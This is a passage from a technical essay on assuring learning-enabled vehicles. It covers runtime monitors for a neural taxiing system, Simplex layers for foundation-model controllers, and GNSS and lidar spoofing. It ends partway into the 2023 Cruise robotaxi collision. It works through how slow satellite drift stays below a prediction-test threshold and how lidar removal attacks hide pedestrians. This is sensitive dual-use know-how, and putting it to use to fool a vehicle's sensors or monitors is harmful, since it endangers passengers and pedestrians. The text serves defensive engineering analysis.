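On unseen pictures from the same conditions, 68 per cent of the errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91 per cent within two. A normal distribution would give 68 and 95, so the predictions were fairly good but slightly overconfident about large errors. Uncertainty rose in fog and at 6 p.m., neither of which was in the training data. It was also high for roughly the first 350 pictures of a run at clear noon, where some errors fell outside even the wide two-deviation band. Asaadi and colleagues suspected that their 600 examples included too few from those conditions.

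Their model shares a weakness with the network because it uses features the network has already extracted rather than the raw picture. If two very different scenes produce similar features, the network and the check on it may fail together, which is a common-cause failure.

In a later study, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, moved from the network's error to the position of the whole aircraft. They defined an assurance measure, a probability computed during operation that a stated property holds. Here it was

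$$\Pr(|\text{cross-track error}| < 2 \text{ metres}).$$

To compute it, they built a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables that describes how quantities at one moment affect those at the next. It took as inputs the picture, the perception network's estimates of cross-track and heading error, and a signal from a detector of abnormal pictures, and it produced a probability for each of nine bands across the runway. They fitted it with about 37,000 simulator pictures. It looked ahead in six steps of 0.33 seconds, a period based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit.

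If the model's estimated probability that the aircraft was beyond the limit was 30 per cent or more, the claim of safe taxiing no longer held. The aircraft could therefore stop even when it was probably still within the limit. The researchers and their industrial partners chose 30 per cent to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the risk of stopping too often. The system used the probability to choose one of three commands: stop, slow down or continue.

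The table compares the taxiing system's own estimates with the assurance model. A violation is a position more than 2 metres from the centreline.

| Training pictures of the network | Test conditions | Violations recognised, taxiing system alone | Violations recognised, assurance model | Safe positions recognised, taxiing system alone | Safe positions recognised, assurance model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
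| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

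Under an overcast sky at 12:15, the taxiing system almost always estimated that the aircraft was near the centreline, wherever it really was. The assurance model detected nearly all the violations but wrongly flagged a fifth of the safe positions. In clear weather at 11:45, it missed a fifth of the violations. Asaadi and colleagues called themselves cautiously optimistic, which seems right given that they tested five conditions in one simulator, with the aircraft taxiing at constant speed.

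These figures are also far from what is required of aviation's most critical functions. Hobbs and colleagues write that "extremely improbable" in commercial aviation means a probability of one in a billion. If a monitor missed 1 violation in 100, keeping undetected violations below one in a billion hours would require the taxiing system to stray no more than once in 10 million hours. A regulator might accept a weaker target, since leaving a taxiway at low speed is usually less serious than a crash in flight, but the gap is large.

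Assurance measures are part of what the researchers call a dynamic assurance case. Engineers finish an ordinary safety case before a system enters service. A dynamic one adds quantities that the system recalculates as it runs, so the system can act when support for a claim weakens. In this scheme, the written argument is for people, who revise it between missions.

A newer approach replaces the network's single estimate with a set of possible positions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that sizes such a set so that it contains the true value with a stated probability. A shield then limits the vehicle's actions to account for the uncertainty. The test vehicle was a simulated wheeled robot on a taxiway. The stated probability holds if the pictures taken in operation resemble the calibration pictures, so fog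 could invalidate this guarantee as well.

### Alarms about unfamiliar pictures

Some monitors raise an alarm when an input doesn't resemble the training data, without estimating the error. The detector of abnormal pictures in the taxiing model does this, and the first study's Gaussian process could do the same by raising an alarm whenever its uncertainty is unusually high.

These monitors have a base-rate problem. Suppose that 1 picture in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar pictures but also 1 per cent of familiar ones. A million pictures include 100 unfamiliar ones, of which it flags 95. They also include 999,900 familiar ones, of which it flags 9,999. The probability that an alarm is right is

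$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0094,$$

or about 1 in 106. At three pictures a second, there would be a false alarm every 33 seconds on average, and an aircraft that stopped for each of them would make little progress. Catching every unfamiliar picture would hardly help, since about 1 alarm in 101 would then be right. Reducing false alarms to 1 in 10,000 familiar pictures would make about half of the alarms correct.

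Designers could have the monitor act only after several alarms in a row. However, successive pictures of a runway are nearly identical, so whatever causes one false alarm will often cause the next two. Three false alarms in a row are therefore more likely than if they were independent, when they would occur about once in a million times. Waiting for two more pictures also takes two thirds of a second, in which an aircraft at 10 metres per second travels almost 7 metres.

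The calculation assumes that the one picture in 10,000 that is unfamiliar turns up at random, which is too pessimistic for some conditions. Fog, for example, affects every picture for an hour and then none for a week. During that hour the monitor would flag 95 per cent of pictures, which could easily be distinguished from the usual 1 per cent within a few seconds. The base-rate problem is worst for brief, isolated oddities, such as a reflection or an object that passes close to the camera. A milder response to alarms also makes false ones less disruptive, and slowing down at the first alarm shortens the distance the aircraft needs if it has to stop.

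A more basic difficulty is that an unfamiliar picture is an unreliable sign of a wrong estimate. The network may steer correctly in light fog. It may also fail on an ordinary picture, as the last row of the table suggests. That network was trained on clear mornings, yet it detected only a fifth of the violations late on a clear morning. A monitor that checked for unfamiliar weather or light might have raised no alarm.

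### Whether a learned monitor needs a monitor

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) makes the main objection to this approach. Many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned. If engineers cannot establish how often the steering network fails, they cannot establish how often a second network that monitors it fails.

The objection is especially strong in aviation because of how the industry divides up its safety work. Developers assign each function a development assurance level, from A for the most critical to E. Under current practice, they can build a complex function to level C if a monitor and backup at level A protect it. Fenn and colleagues list three requirements for using this arrangement with a neural network: the network must reach at least level C, the monitor must correctly detect all the network's failures under all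 operating conditions, and no network failure may disable the monitor. Engineers can probably meet the third requirement by isolating the network and monitor from each other, but Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can meet the first two. They also note that developers may claim the reduction to level C only once in a design, so adding more monitors does not lower the required level further.

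One option is to monitor something simpler than the camera image. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposed several monitors for the Boeing system, built with conventional algorithms that engineers can verify. They could check the network's outputs against fixed bounds or directly check whether the aircraft was on the runway. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the finished demonstration kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the learned component. The team had simulated a defect for this purpose, according to the programme's website, Assured Autonomy. This was a fair test of the mechanism, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many natural defects the monitors would catch. The developers themselves asked whether monitors and backups could be easier to verify than the network.

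For taxiing, a monitor depends on having another source of position. This source can be less accurate than the camera. If it were as good, the aircraft could steer by it and would not need the network. A sensor accurate to 3 metres is too coarse for following a centreline, but it can confirm that an aircraft near the middle of a 45-metre-wide runway is not about to leave the pavement. The F-16 system similarly uses a terrain map that is no use for aerial combat but is good enough to predict a crash.

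A separate sensor could also detect conditions in which the network is known to perform poorly, such as low light. Fenn and colleagues discuss an objection from Jha and others, who argue that the main system's perception will always be better equipped than the monitor's, so the monitor should use the same inputs. This would give the monitor better data but make it less independent. That seems a poor choice for a monitor meant to catch perception errors, unless some other check covers the shared camera.

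Another response is to keep the learned part out of the final decision. In Black-Box Simplex, networks can generate any plan, but a conventional program must check it before it is carried out. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a simpler protection for networks that store large aviation data tables in compressed form. Engineers find the inputs that the network gets wrong and put the correct answers in a lookup table, which is used instead of the network for those inputs. A worse network needs a larger table but can be just as safe. This works because the correct answers are available in advance. Nobody could make such a table for a camera, because there are far too many possible images to list.

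Asaadi and colleagues argued that their own model is small and that engineers can inspect and formally verify it. This is partly convincing, because the model's structure is easy to follow. But it relates images to positions through 280 decision trees that were also fitted to data, and the researchers left assuring the software for later work. A later paper by He and Schumann, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, extends a statistical analysis tool to help developers of taxiing systems meet the European aviation regulator's objectives for machine learning.

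The objection therefore succeeds when a learned monitor is the only protection, but it is much weaker when the monitor can only make the aircraft more cautious and a separate conventional check guards against crossing the runway edge. If the monitor misses a problem, the aircraft still has the conventional check, and if it raises a false alarm, the aircraft is delayed.

### Missions and foundation models

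Researchers have begun to test these designs beyond a single simulated aircraft. *SAFE-TAXI* (2025) combines runtime assurance with a way to resolve conflicts between aircraft, and tests the combination on four small real aircraft taxiing at the same time.

A monitor protects only the properties its designers specified. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) showed this by introducing faults into a simulated car's high-level commands, so that it skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted area or used up its travel budget. These faults need not cause a collision. Over 108 runs, a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of them, and the car completed 44 per cent of its missions, the same as with no monitor.

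A second monitor checked the mission rules, but only against the car's current state. It detected problems in 41 per cent of runs, often too late, and the success rate stayed at 44 per cent. Tsai and Hariri's monitor simulated the consequences of each command before the car carried it out, and raised the success rate to 73 per cent. This is good evidence that the switching rule should include look-ahead, at least in a simulation whose faults the researchers designed. The car still failed in 27 per cent of its missions, against 56 per cent with no monitor. Some faults went undetected, and the fallback could not always rescue the mission.

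Stating the right properties becomes harder when the complex controller includes a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can interpret scenes and plan in general terms. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use such models. The model may propose actions, but it can carry them out only while the monitor confirms the conditions for safe operation. If a problem is local, a shield rejects or alters a single action. If the assumptions behind the model's competence fail, a verified controller takes over and might brake, hover or abort the mission.

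Their proposal is a research agenda rather than a tested system, and they acknowledge its gaps. Engineers can use tests to choose the level of uncertainty at which a monitor should intervene, but Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold chosen this way is not a formal guarantee. Some properties cannot be monitored because they depend on future events or on facts that no sensor measures. The monitor also relies on a learned component to produce an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects and their positions. If that component leaves out a pedestrian, the monitor can process the list correctly and still approve a dangerous action. The taxiing monitor has the same problem when it takes the aircraft's position from the network it is supposed to check.

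## False position and lidar signals: attacks on what vehicles and drones sense

A perception system may fail to detect a pedestrian by accident, but a person at the roadside with the right laser can also cause this failure deliberately. Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. Because the signal arrives through the sensor, the attacker needs no access to the vehicle's software, and passwords and encrypted updates don't prevent the attack. Satellite navigation and lidar are both vulnerable.

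### Why rarity is no protection

Engineers can accept a dangerous condition if it is rare enough. Suppose an unlucky arrangement of reflections hides a pedestrian from a lidar once in 100 million kilometres. As an accident, that may be tolerable. But someone who can reproduce the effect chooses where and when it happens, and the natural frequency no longer has any bearing on the risk. The probability of harm from an attack has three factors:

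$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \Pr(\text{attempt}) \times \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}) \times \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{success}).$$

Experiments can help estimate how likely an attack is to succeed and to cause harm. How likely someone is to attempt one depends on people's motives and the cost of the equipment, and this can change within weeks of a method becoming public.

Attackers also search for weak points. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) simulated a spoofing device beside the route of a vehicle that finds its position by matching lidar measurements to its surroundings. False lidar points caused an average position error of 0.7 metres when they placed the device at 200 random locations, and 11 metres when they placed it where their analysis showed the matching was most fragile. For an attack that erased points instead, the average error rose from 1.1 to 14.1 metres.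 Testing this vehicle under randomly sampled conditions would therefore have revealed little of its vulnerability.

Developers can run the same analysis before an attacker does. Streets with buildings on all sides score well because the vehicle can still match the parts of the scene the attack does not reach. Open areas score badly because most of the useful features may lie in one direction. Nagata and colleagues suggest using the score to decide which sites need more sensors.

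### From a false signal to a wrong movement

A receiver for a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS, calculates its position from the arrival times of very weak radio signals. Kassas distinguishes two kinds of interference in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*. Jamming drowns out the signals with noise, so the receiver can't calculate a position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so the receiver keeps reporting a position that looks normal.

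A lidar calculates distance from the time its laser pulses take to return. Stronger laser light from another source can overwrite the genuine returns. An injection attack adds points, for example to create a wall that isn't there, while a removal attack erases the points of a real object.

A false measurement makes a vehicle move wrongly only if the error persists through several stages of processing. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on attacks and defences and traces these paths from sensor to physical effect. The path is short for a false position. If counterfeit signals shift a car's estimated position one metre to the left, the planner still aims for the middle of the lane, so the car steers one metre to the right, where its estimated position is centred.

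A ghost vehicle has to pass through more stages of software before it can make the car brake. The detector has to report it in several successive measurements before the tracking software treats it as a moving object. The prediction software then extends its path, and the planner brakes if that path crosses the car's. Zhang and colleagues point out that prediction makes some attacks easier, because a ghost at medium range can cause hard braking if its predicted path brings it close. A convincing object a few metres away is harder to fake because it needs many closely spaced points.

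Position errors can also affect how a vehicle perceives other road users, because it uses its own position to place them on the map. Zhang and colleagues tested this on recorded driving data by shifting the car's own position by less than a metre. In a single illustrative case, the prediction software forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. The case shows that a satellite-navigation attack can cause what looks like a perception failure.

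### Comparing each measurement with a prediction

The standard defence uses the vehicle's own motion. From its last estimated position and its speed, the software predicts what the next satellite reading should be. If the measured value is $z$, the predicted value is $\hat z$, and $S$ is the variance expected in the difference between them, the test is

$$d^2 = \frac{(z-\hat z)^2}{S}, \qquad \text{alarm if } d^2 > T.$$

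Dividing by $S$ makes the test stricter when the sensor and the prediction are both precise. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) describes the general form of such alarms, in which software scores how far current behaviour departs from a model of normal behaviour. An inaccurate model leads to false alarms, missed attacks or both.

Suppose the receiver's noise has a variance of 3.2 square metres and the prediction's is 0.8, so $S = 4$ and the standard deviation is 2 metres. With a threshold of 9, the alarm goes off when the difference exceeds 6 metres. If the noise follows a normal distribution, this happens by chance about once in 370 readings. After each accepted reading, a Kalman filter with these variances moves the estimate a fifth of the way from the prediction to the measurement.

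Suppose an attacker shifts the satellite-derived position by 12 metres, either all at once or by 0.2 metres a second for a minute. The results below assume one reading a second and no random noise.

| Attack | Time | False displacement | Difference from prediction | $d^2$ | Error in the estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 1 s | 12 m | 12 m | 36 | None, if the software rejects the reading |
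| Drift | 1 s | 0.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.01 | 0.04 m |
| Drift | 10 s | 2 m | 0.89 m | 0.20 | 1.3 m |
| Drift | 60 s | 12 m | 1.0 m | 0.25 | 11.2 m |

The jump sets off the alarm immediately, but the drift stays well below the threshold because each accepted reading shifts the estimate used for the next prediction. With ordinary noise added, the drift would raise the alarm rate from about once in 370 seconds to once in 155, a change too small to distinguish from chance within a minute.

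Real attackers exploit this weakness. Bulusu's survey *SoK* (2025), which has the same short title as Zhang's, describes false signals shaped to match an estimator's noise model. Zhang and colleagues report that satellite spoofing often introduces small errors and then increases them. They say the main practical obstacle for attackers is keeping the false signal on a moving vehicle without interruption.

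Software can make slow drift harder to hide by adding up small differences over time. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes an inertial monitor of this kind that can detect slow, centimetre-level deviations within a minute. In the example above, the average of 60 noisy differences has a standard deviation of 0.26 metres. The drift produces an average of 0.93 metres, which is 3.6 standard deviations and hard to explain as noise. An attacker can make the drift harder to detect by slowing it down. At 0.05 metres a second, the same 12-metre displacement takes four minutes, and the average difference over that time is only 1.9 standard deviations.

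### What an independent sensor adds

A better comparison uses a reference that the satellite signal has not already corrected. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compare the distance between successive satellite-derived positions with the distance that onboard motion sensors record. They then use a neural network to look for a mismatch that grows over time, based only on current and past data.

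Suppose the car in the example travels at 10 metres a second, and its wheel sensors measure distance to within 0.5 per cent. After a minute it has covered 600 metres, with an uncertainty of 3 metres. If the false signal has drifted 12 metres forwards, then

$$d^2 = \frac{12^2}{3^2 + 3.2 + 3.2} \approx 9.4,$$

where the two terms of 3.2 are the receiver noise at the start and end. This is just above the threshold. But the wheel sensors' error grows with distance. If the attacker takes four minutes, the uncertainty reaches 12 metres, $d^2$ falls to about 1, and the drift is hidden again.

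A map can provide a reference that does not drift. If a camera detects the lane markings and a map gives the position of the lane, the car can check its sideways position to within, say, 0.3 metres however far it has travelled. A sideways drift of 0.2 metres a second then reaches the alarm threshold after about 27 seconds, and a slower drift takes longer but still reaches it. Lane markings do not reveal a forward drift on a straight road, because they look the same all along it. To detect a forward drift, the car needs a landmark such as a junction or a sign.

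Even 27 seconds is too long if the car steers by satellite position. Nagata and colleagues cite 0.29 metres as the deviation that puts a car on the lane line on a local road. The drifting estimate in the example is off by more than that after four seconds. A car therefore has to keep its lane with sensors more precise than a satellite receiver, and can use the satellite position only as a rough check.

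Tsai and colleagues note that adding more sensors of the same type protects against random failures but not against an attacker who knows how that type of sensor works. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* proposes comparing the vehicle behaviour that different sensors indicate, as well as their numerical readings. If the satellite track shows a turn while the camera shows the car going straight, something is wrong, even if every reading passed its own numerical test.

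### Lidar attacks on moving vehicles

Until recently, researchers had tested lidar spoofing mostly indoors or at walking pace. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at a security symposium in February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe building a device that finds and follows a lidar on an approaching car from up to 110 metres away. On a closed private road, a person drove the car at 10 to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The team made four runs at each speed and recorded how often object-detection software missed the pedestrian.

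Sato and colleagues tested two lidars. One had pulse fingerprinting, which lets a lidar check that returning pulses are its own. Manufacturers introduced it to stop neighbouring lidars interfering with each other, but it also blocks many attacks. The researchers developed a removal attack that gets round it. The table gives their results at 60 km/h, next to the share of measurements in which the software missed the pedestrian without an attack.

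| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting, attack succeeds | No fingerprinting, missed without attack | Fingerprinting, attack succeeds | Fingerprinting, missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

Sato and colleagues give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres, not counting reaction time. If the pedestrian were in the lane and an attack on the lidar without fingerprinting hid them until the car was 20 metres away, a car that took half a second to respond would still be travelling at about 39 km/h when it reached them.

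The evidence that the attack works on the other lidar is weaker than the success rates suggest. At 20 to 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the attack had no visible effect there, though it did further away. The researchers attribute the attack's drop in effectiveness at closer range mainly to their own receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light, and they expect better equipment to fix this.

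A person was driving in these tests, so they show what the software would have missed but not how an autonomous car would have responded. The team therefore ran a second set of tests with a small autonomous vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under a removal attack, it hit the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. When the team injected a fake wall, the vehicle braked from 15 km/h and stayed stopped until the attack ended. No test combined high speed with autonomous control. Sato and colleagues think the results very likely carry over to fast autonomous vehicles, which is plausible for vehicles that, like this one, detect objects by lidar alone.

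Nagata and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the high-speed study, attacked the position estimate instead. They drove a lidar-equipped ground vehicle past a spoofing device and ran three widely used localisation programs on the data. Erasing points caused errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres, and adding false ones caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. All exceed the 0.29 metres that puts a car on the lane line. However, the team measured errors in the estimated position, not departures from the road. The vehicle also had no inertial sensors or satellite receiver in use, which might have corrected the errors. The team limited the lidar's range to 50 metres to vary the difficulty along the route, which may have left the programs with fewer features to match.

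### Laboratory success and whole vehicles

The field trial also reversed the ranking from Nagata and colleagues' simulations, in which adding false points had looked more effective than erasing real ones. Outdoors, the device could not synchronise well enough with the lidar and injected points into only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 scanning layers. Erasing points requires less precise timing, so it worked better.

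Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their review had been tried against a vehicle that combines several types of sensor. On such a vehicle, the camera may still detect an object that disappears from the lidar data. Some attacks also require knowledge that an outsider is unlikely to have, such as the victim's current lidar data. Others work on a single measurement but not on a sequence, and keeping up a false prediction over six successive measurements proved much harder than producing it once.

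Ordinary engineering choices can defeat attacks that their designers did not anticipate. One published attack places objects around a parked car to make the victim's software predict that the car is about to move. Zhang and colleagues point out that this attack would fail against Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, because Apollo does not predict the movement of stationary objects. A summary by daily.dev describes tests of commercial traffic-sign readers in which some academic attacks succeeded every time against particular functions but did not work across products. One reason was that the commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected, so briefly hiding a sign is not enough.

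None of this proves that commercial vehicles are safe from spoofing, because a failed laboratory attack shows only that one attack did not work, and attackers can try others. Companies do not publish their full sensor designs, and Sato and colleagues, who warned manufacturers before publishing, acknowledge that robotaxis may have defences of their own. Combining sensors also gives attackers a new target. Zhang and colleagues cite one attack on the lidar alone, designed so that the lidar data would outweigh the camera data when the software merged them, and another that used a physical object to deceive both sensors at once.

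### Ships off Iran in 2026

Interference with satellite navigation, by contrast, already happens on a large scale. Hunt (2026) reported in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* that ships' navigation systems began to show false positions within a day of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran. Some vessels appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant or elsewhere on land. The shipping intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 affected commercial ships in Emirati, Qatari, Omani and Iranian waters on 28 February. Another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, counted 655 vessels up to 3 March, with most events lasting three to four hours. The totals clearly depend on how the ships were counted.

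Armed forces use jamming and spoofing to throw off drones and missiles, but the signals reach everyone in the area, including the commercial ships, which were not the target. The interference was a common-cause failure in two ways. It affected hundreds of vessels at once, and it corrupted the Automatic Identification System, which ships use to broadcast their positions and avoid collisions. A crew that had lost its own position could not rely on the reported positions of other ships either, and some tankers turned back.

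The prediction test easily detects the jump when a ship appears to be at an airport, but the crew must still work out where the ship is. Showing that interference caused harm is also much harder than showing that it occurred. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reports Windward's judgment that spoofing had probably caused the container ship *MSC Antonia* to run aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. The owner had not publicly confirmed this when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

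Interference is no longer rare in shipping, so designers of autonomous ships have to treat it as an ordinary operating condition. Jamming incidents averaged 5,131 a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to Windward figures cited in PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*.

### What a vehicle can do after the alarm

After an alarm, the software has to work out which sensor is wrong. If two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one to ignore. A third can settle it, provided the attacker hasn't compromised two of the three.

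Dropping the false satellite signal does not correct the position error it has already caused, which is 11.2 metres after a minute in the drift example. To reduce this error, the software can store recent measurements, go back to an estimate from before the attack, and recalculate the position from the wheel sensors alone. This would leave an uncertainty of about 3 metres in the distance travelled, plus any error in the old estimate. But nobody knows when a slow drift began, so the software may go back to an estimate that was already false.

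The vehicle can then continue for a limited distance. Suppose the car's position estimate starts out correct and, without outside references, its sideways error grows by 0.5 metres per 100 metres travelled. The error reaches the 0.29-metre limit after 58 metres. At 10 metres a second, with a half-second delay and gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 30 metres to stop. That leaves less than three seconds to find another reference before it must brake.

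Removal attacks call for a different response, because the missing object could be anywhere in the affected area. Sato and colleagues think software could recognise the attack, since it leaves a distinctive random pattern in the lidar data. They describe how to recover as an open problem that depends on the situation, but expect slowing down to help. Their figures support this. With a half-second delay and the braking rate implied by their 20-metre figure, a car travelling at about 48 km/h could stop for a pedestrian who reappears 20 metres ahead. A modest reduction in speed could therefore prevent a serious collision.

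An attacker may also want the vehicle to slow down or stop. The injected wall kept Sato's test vehicle stationary for as long as the laser was on, and an attacker could block a junction the same way. A vehicle that stops for an object only its lidar detects should check with its other sensors or ask for remote assistance before it stays stopped for long. Tsai and colleagues propose switching to a verified fallback module when a detector flags the main one, but this works only if the fallback does not use data from the sensor under attack.

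Aviation shows that recovery is easier when an independent system is already in place. On 9 November 2026, interference disrupted satellite navigation over the Netherlands for about 20 minutes. Air traffic control considered jamming the likely cause, though nobody had established the source. Seven flights approaching Amsterdam reported problems, and all landed safely using alternative systems, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) mentions one such alternative, the instrument landing system, which guides aircraft with signals from the ground.

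A backup can also prove unreliable. In August 2026, an Airbus A350 flying from Paris to Réunion encountered jamming over the Red Sea. During the descent, the crew noticed errors in the distances from ground radio beacons, and they landed by sight. BEA, the French accident investigator, describes the event in *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HMIX operated by French Bee* but has not finished its inquiry. This third option depended on seeing the runway, which the crew could not have counted on in fog.

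Small drones often have fewer navigation sources to fall back on. During a test flight over Salisbury Plain in December 2025, a fault in a drone's navigation module took it outside its permitted area. The operator confirmed that the drone was over safe ground and ended the flight, wrecking the drone. The operator later added a clear alert for the remote pilot and software that can switch to other navigation sources. The British accident investigator, the AAIB, does not attribute the fault to an attack, but the same changes would also help during one.

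Designers generally prefer losing a position signal to receiving a false one, because software and crews can respond to a loss they know about. A known loss is safer only if they have another way to navigate. At the White Sands range in New Mexico, the US Army placed jammers around the perimeter so that counterfeit test signals would not mislead civilian aircraft, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). American investigators are now examining whether jamming contributed to a medical aircraft's fatal crash nearby in May 2026.

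### Whether to merge safety and security analysis

Engineers have traditionally treated safety as protection against random faults and security as protection against deliberate acts, with separate teams, methods and standards. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, argue for combining the two in robots and vehicles. An attacker's laser can cause the same perception failure as a chance reflection, and lead to the same collision. Separate teams that each examine their own part may miss a chain of events that runs from software to sensors to brakes. Feng and colleagues cite the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 as a sign that standards bodies are moving toward combining safety and security.

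Protective measures also conflict, which is perhaps a stronger reason for joint analysis. Sato and colleagues explain that more elaborate pulse fingerprinting would make a lidar harder to deceive but would need more laser light per measurement. The extra light could harm people's eyes, and diverting power to authentication would shorten the lidar's detection range. If they worked separately, a security team might choose the strongest fingerprint and a safety team none. The jammers at White Sands involved a similar trade-off.

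One argument for analysing safety and security separately is that they rely on different evidence. Safety engineers can often estimate how frequently a component fails and compare this with a target. Attacks have no such rate, so analysts who merge the two must either invent a probability for attacks or stop calculating one for component faults. Security findings also go out of date faster, so if both subjects share one approval document, each new attack method could reopen the approval of parts it does not affect. Finally, a safety case benefits from wide scrutiny, but sharing a detailed list of unrepaired weaknesses that widely would help attackers.

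Bulusu observes that control engineers usually assume limits on noise and delay, while security researchers assume that an adversary may break any assumption. Bulusu concludes that the two groups should not work separately, because many failures arise from the interaction between their assumptions. For example, an attacker can shape a signal to look like the noise that an estimator was built to ignore.

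The arguments for separation justify keeping different kinds of evidence apart, but not keeping separate lists of hazards. The safety and security teams can work from one list and review design changes together, while each keeps its own methods and confidential records. The safety case should state which of its claims assume that a sensor is free from attack. When someone publishes a way around pulse fingerprinting, the security team can assess how practical it is, and the safety engineers will know which claims about detecting pedestrians to recheck.

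## The Cruise collision of October 2023 and the manoeuvre that followed

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. The software had misclassified the collision and selected a response meant for a different kind of collision. Investigators found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault, and nobody had attacked the taxi.

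The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) contains reports from two investigations that the company commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Cruise blacked out parts of Exponent's report as confidential business information. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) criticises both reports and uses them to reconstruct the events independently.

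### What the software detected

The taxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian entered the crosswalk against the signal, crossed the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The table compares the software's assessment with the real situation. Times run from the moment the taxi hit her.

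| Time | Taxi's speed | Software's assessment | Real situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 s | 5.5 rising to 13.5 mph | The pedestrian will clear the lane in time | She cleared it but then stopped in the next lane |
| −2.9 s | 17.6 mph | Neither she nor the Nissan will enter the taxi's path | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | 18.4 mph | Intermittent tracking of the pedestrian | She landed in the taxi's lane |
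| −0.25 s | 19.1 mph | An unknown object occupies the space ahead, so brake and steer | She was lying there |
| 0 s | 18.6 mph | Side collision | The front bumper hit her |
| 1.8 s | 0 mph | This is not an acceptable place to stop | The taxi was already in the outermost lane |
| 5.8 s | 7.7 mph or less | The wheel speeds disagree, so stop | She was under the taxi, resisting its motion |

Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the taxi's software tracked both correctly, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software compared those paths only with the taxi's own route and did not check whether the two might hit each other.

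The investigators disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that it would have stopped in time if it had ordered braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's crash. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the taxi would have needed to brake. Koopman argues that a crash involving a pedestrian in the next lane should itself have been a reason to respond.

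Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, since people take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. Koopman objects that the report compares the taxi sometimes with a highly capable robot and sometimes with an ordinary driver. He also points out that the taxi more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

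### Why the taxi moved off

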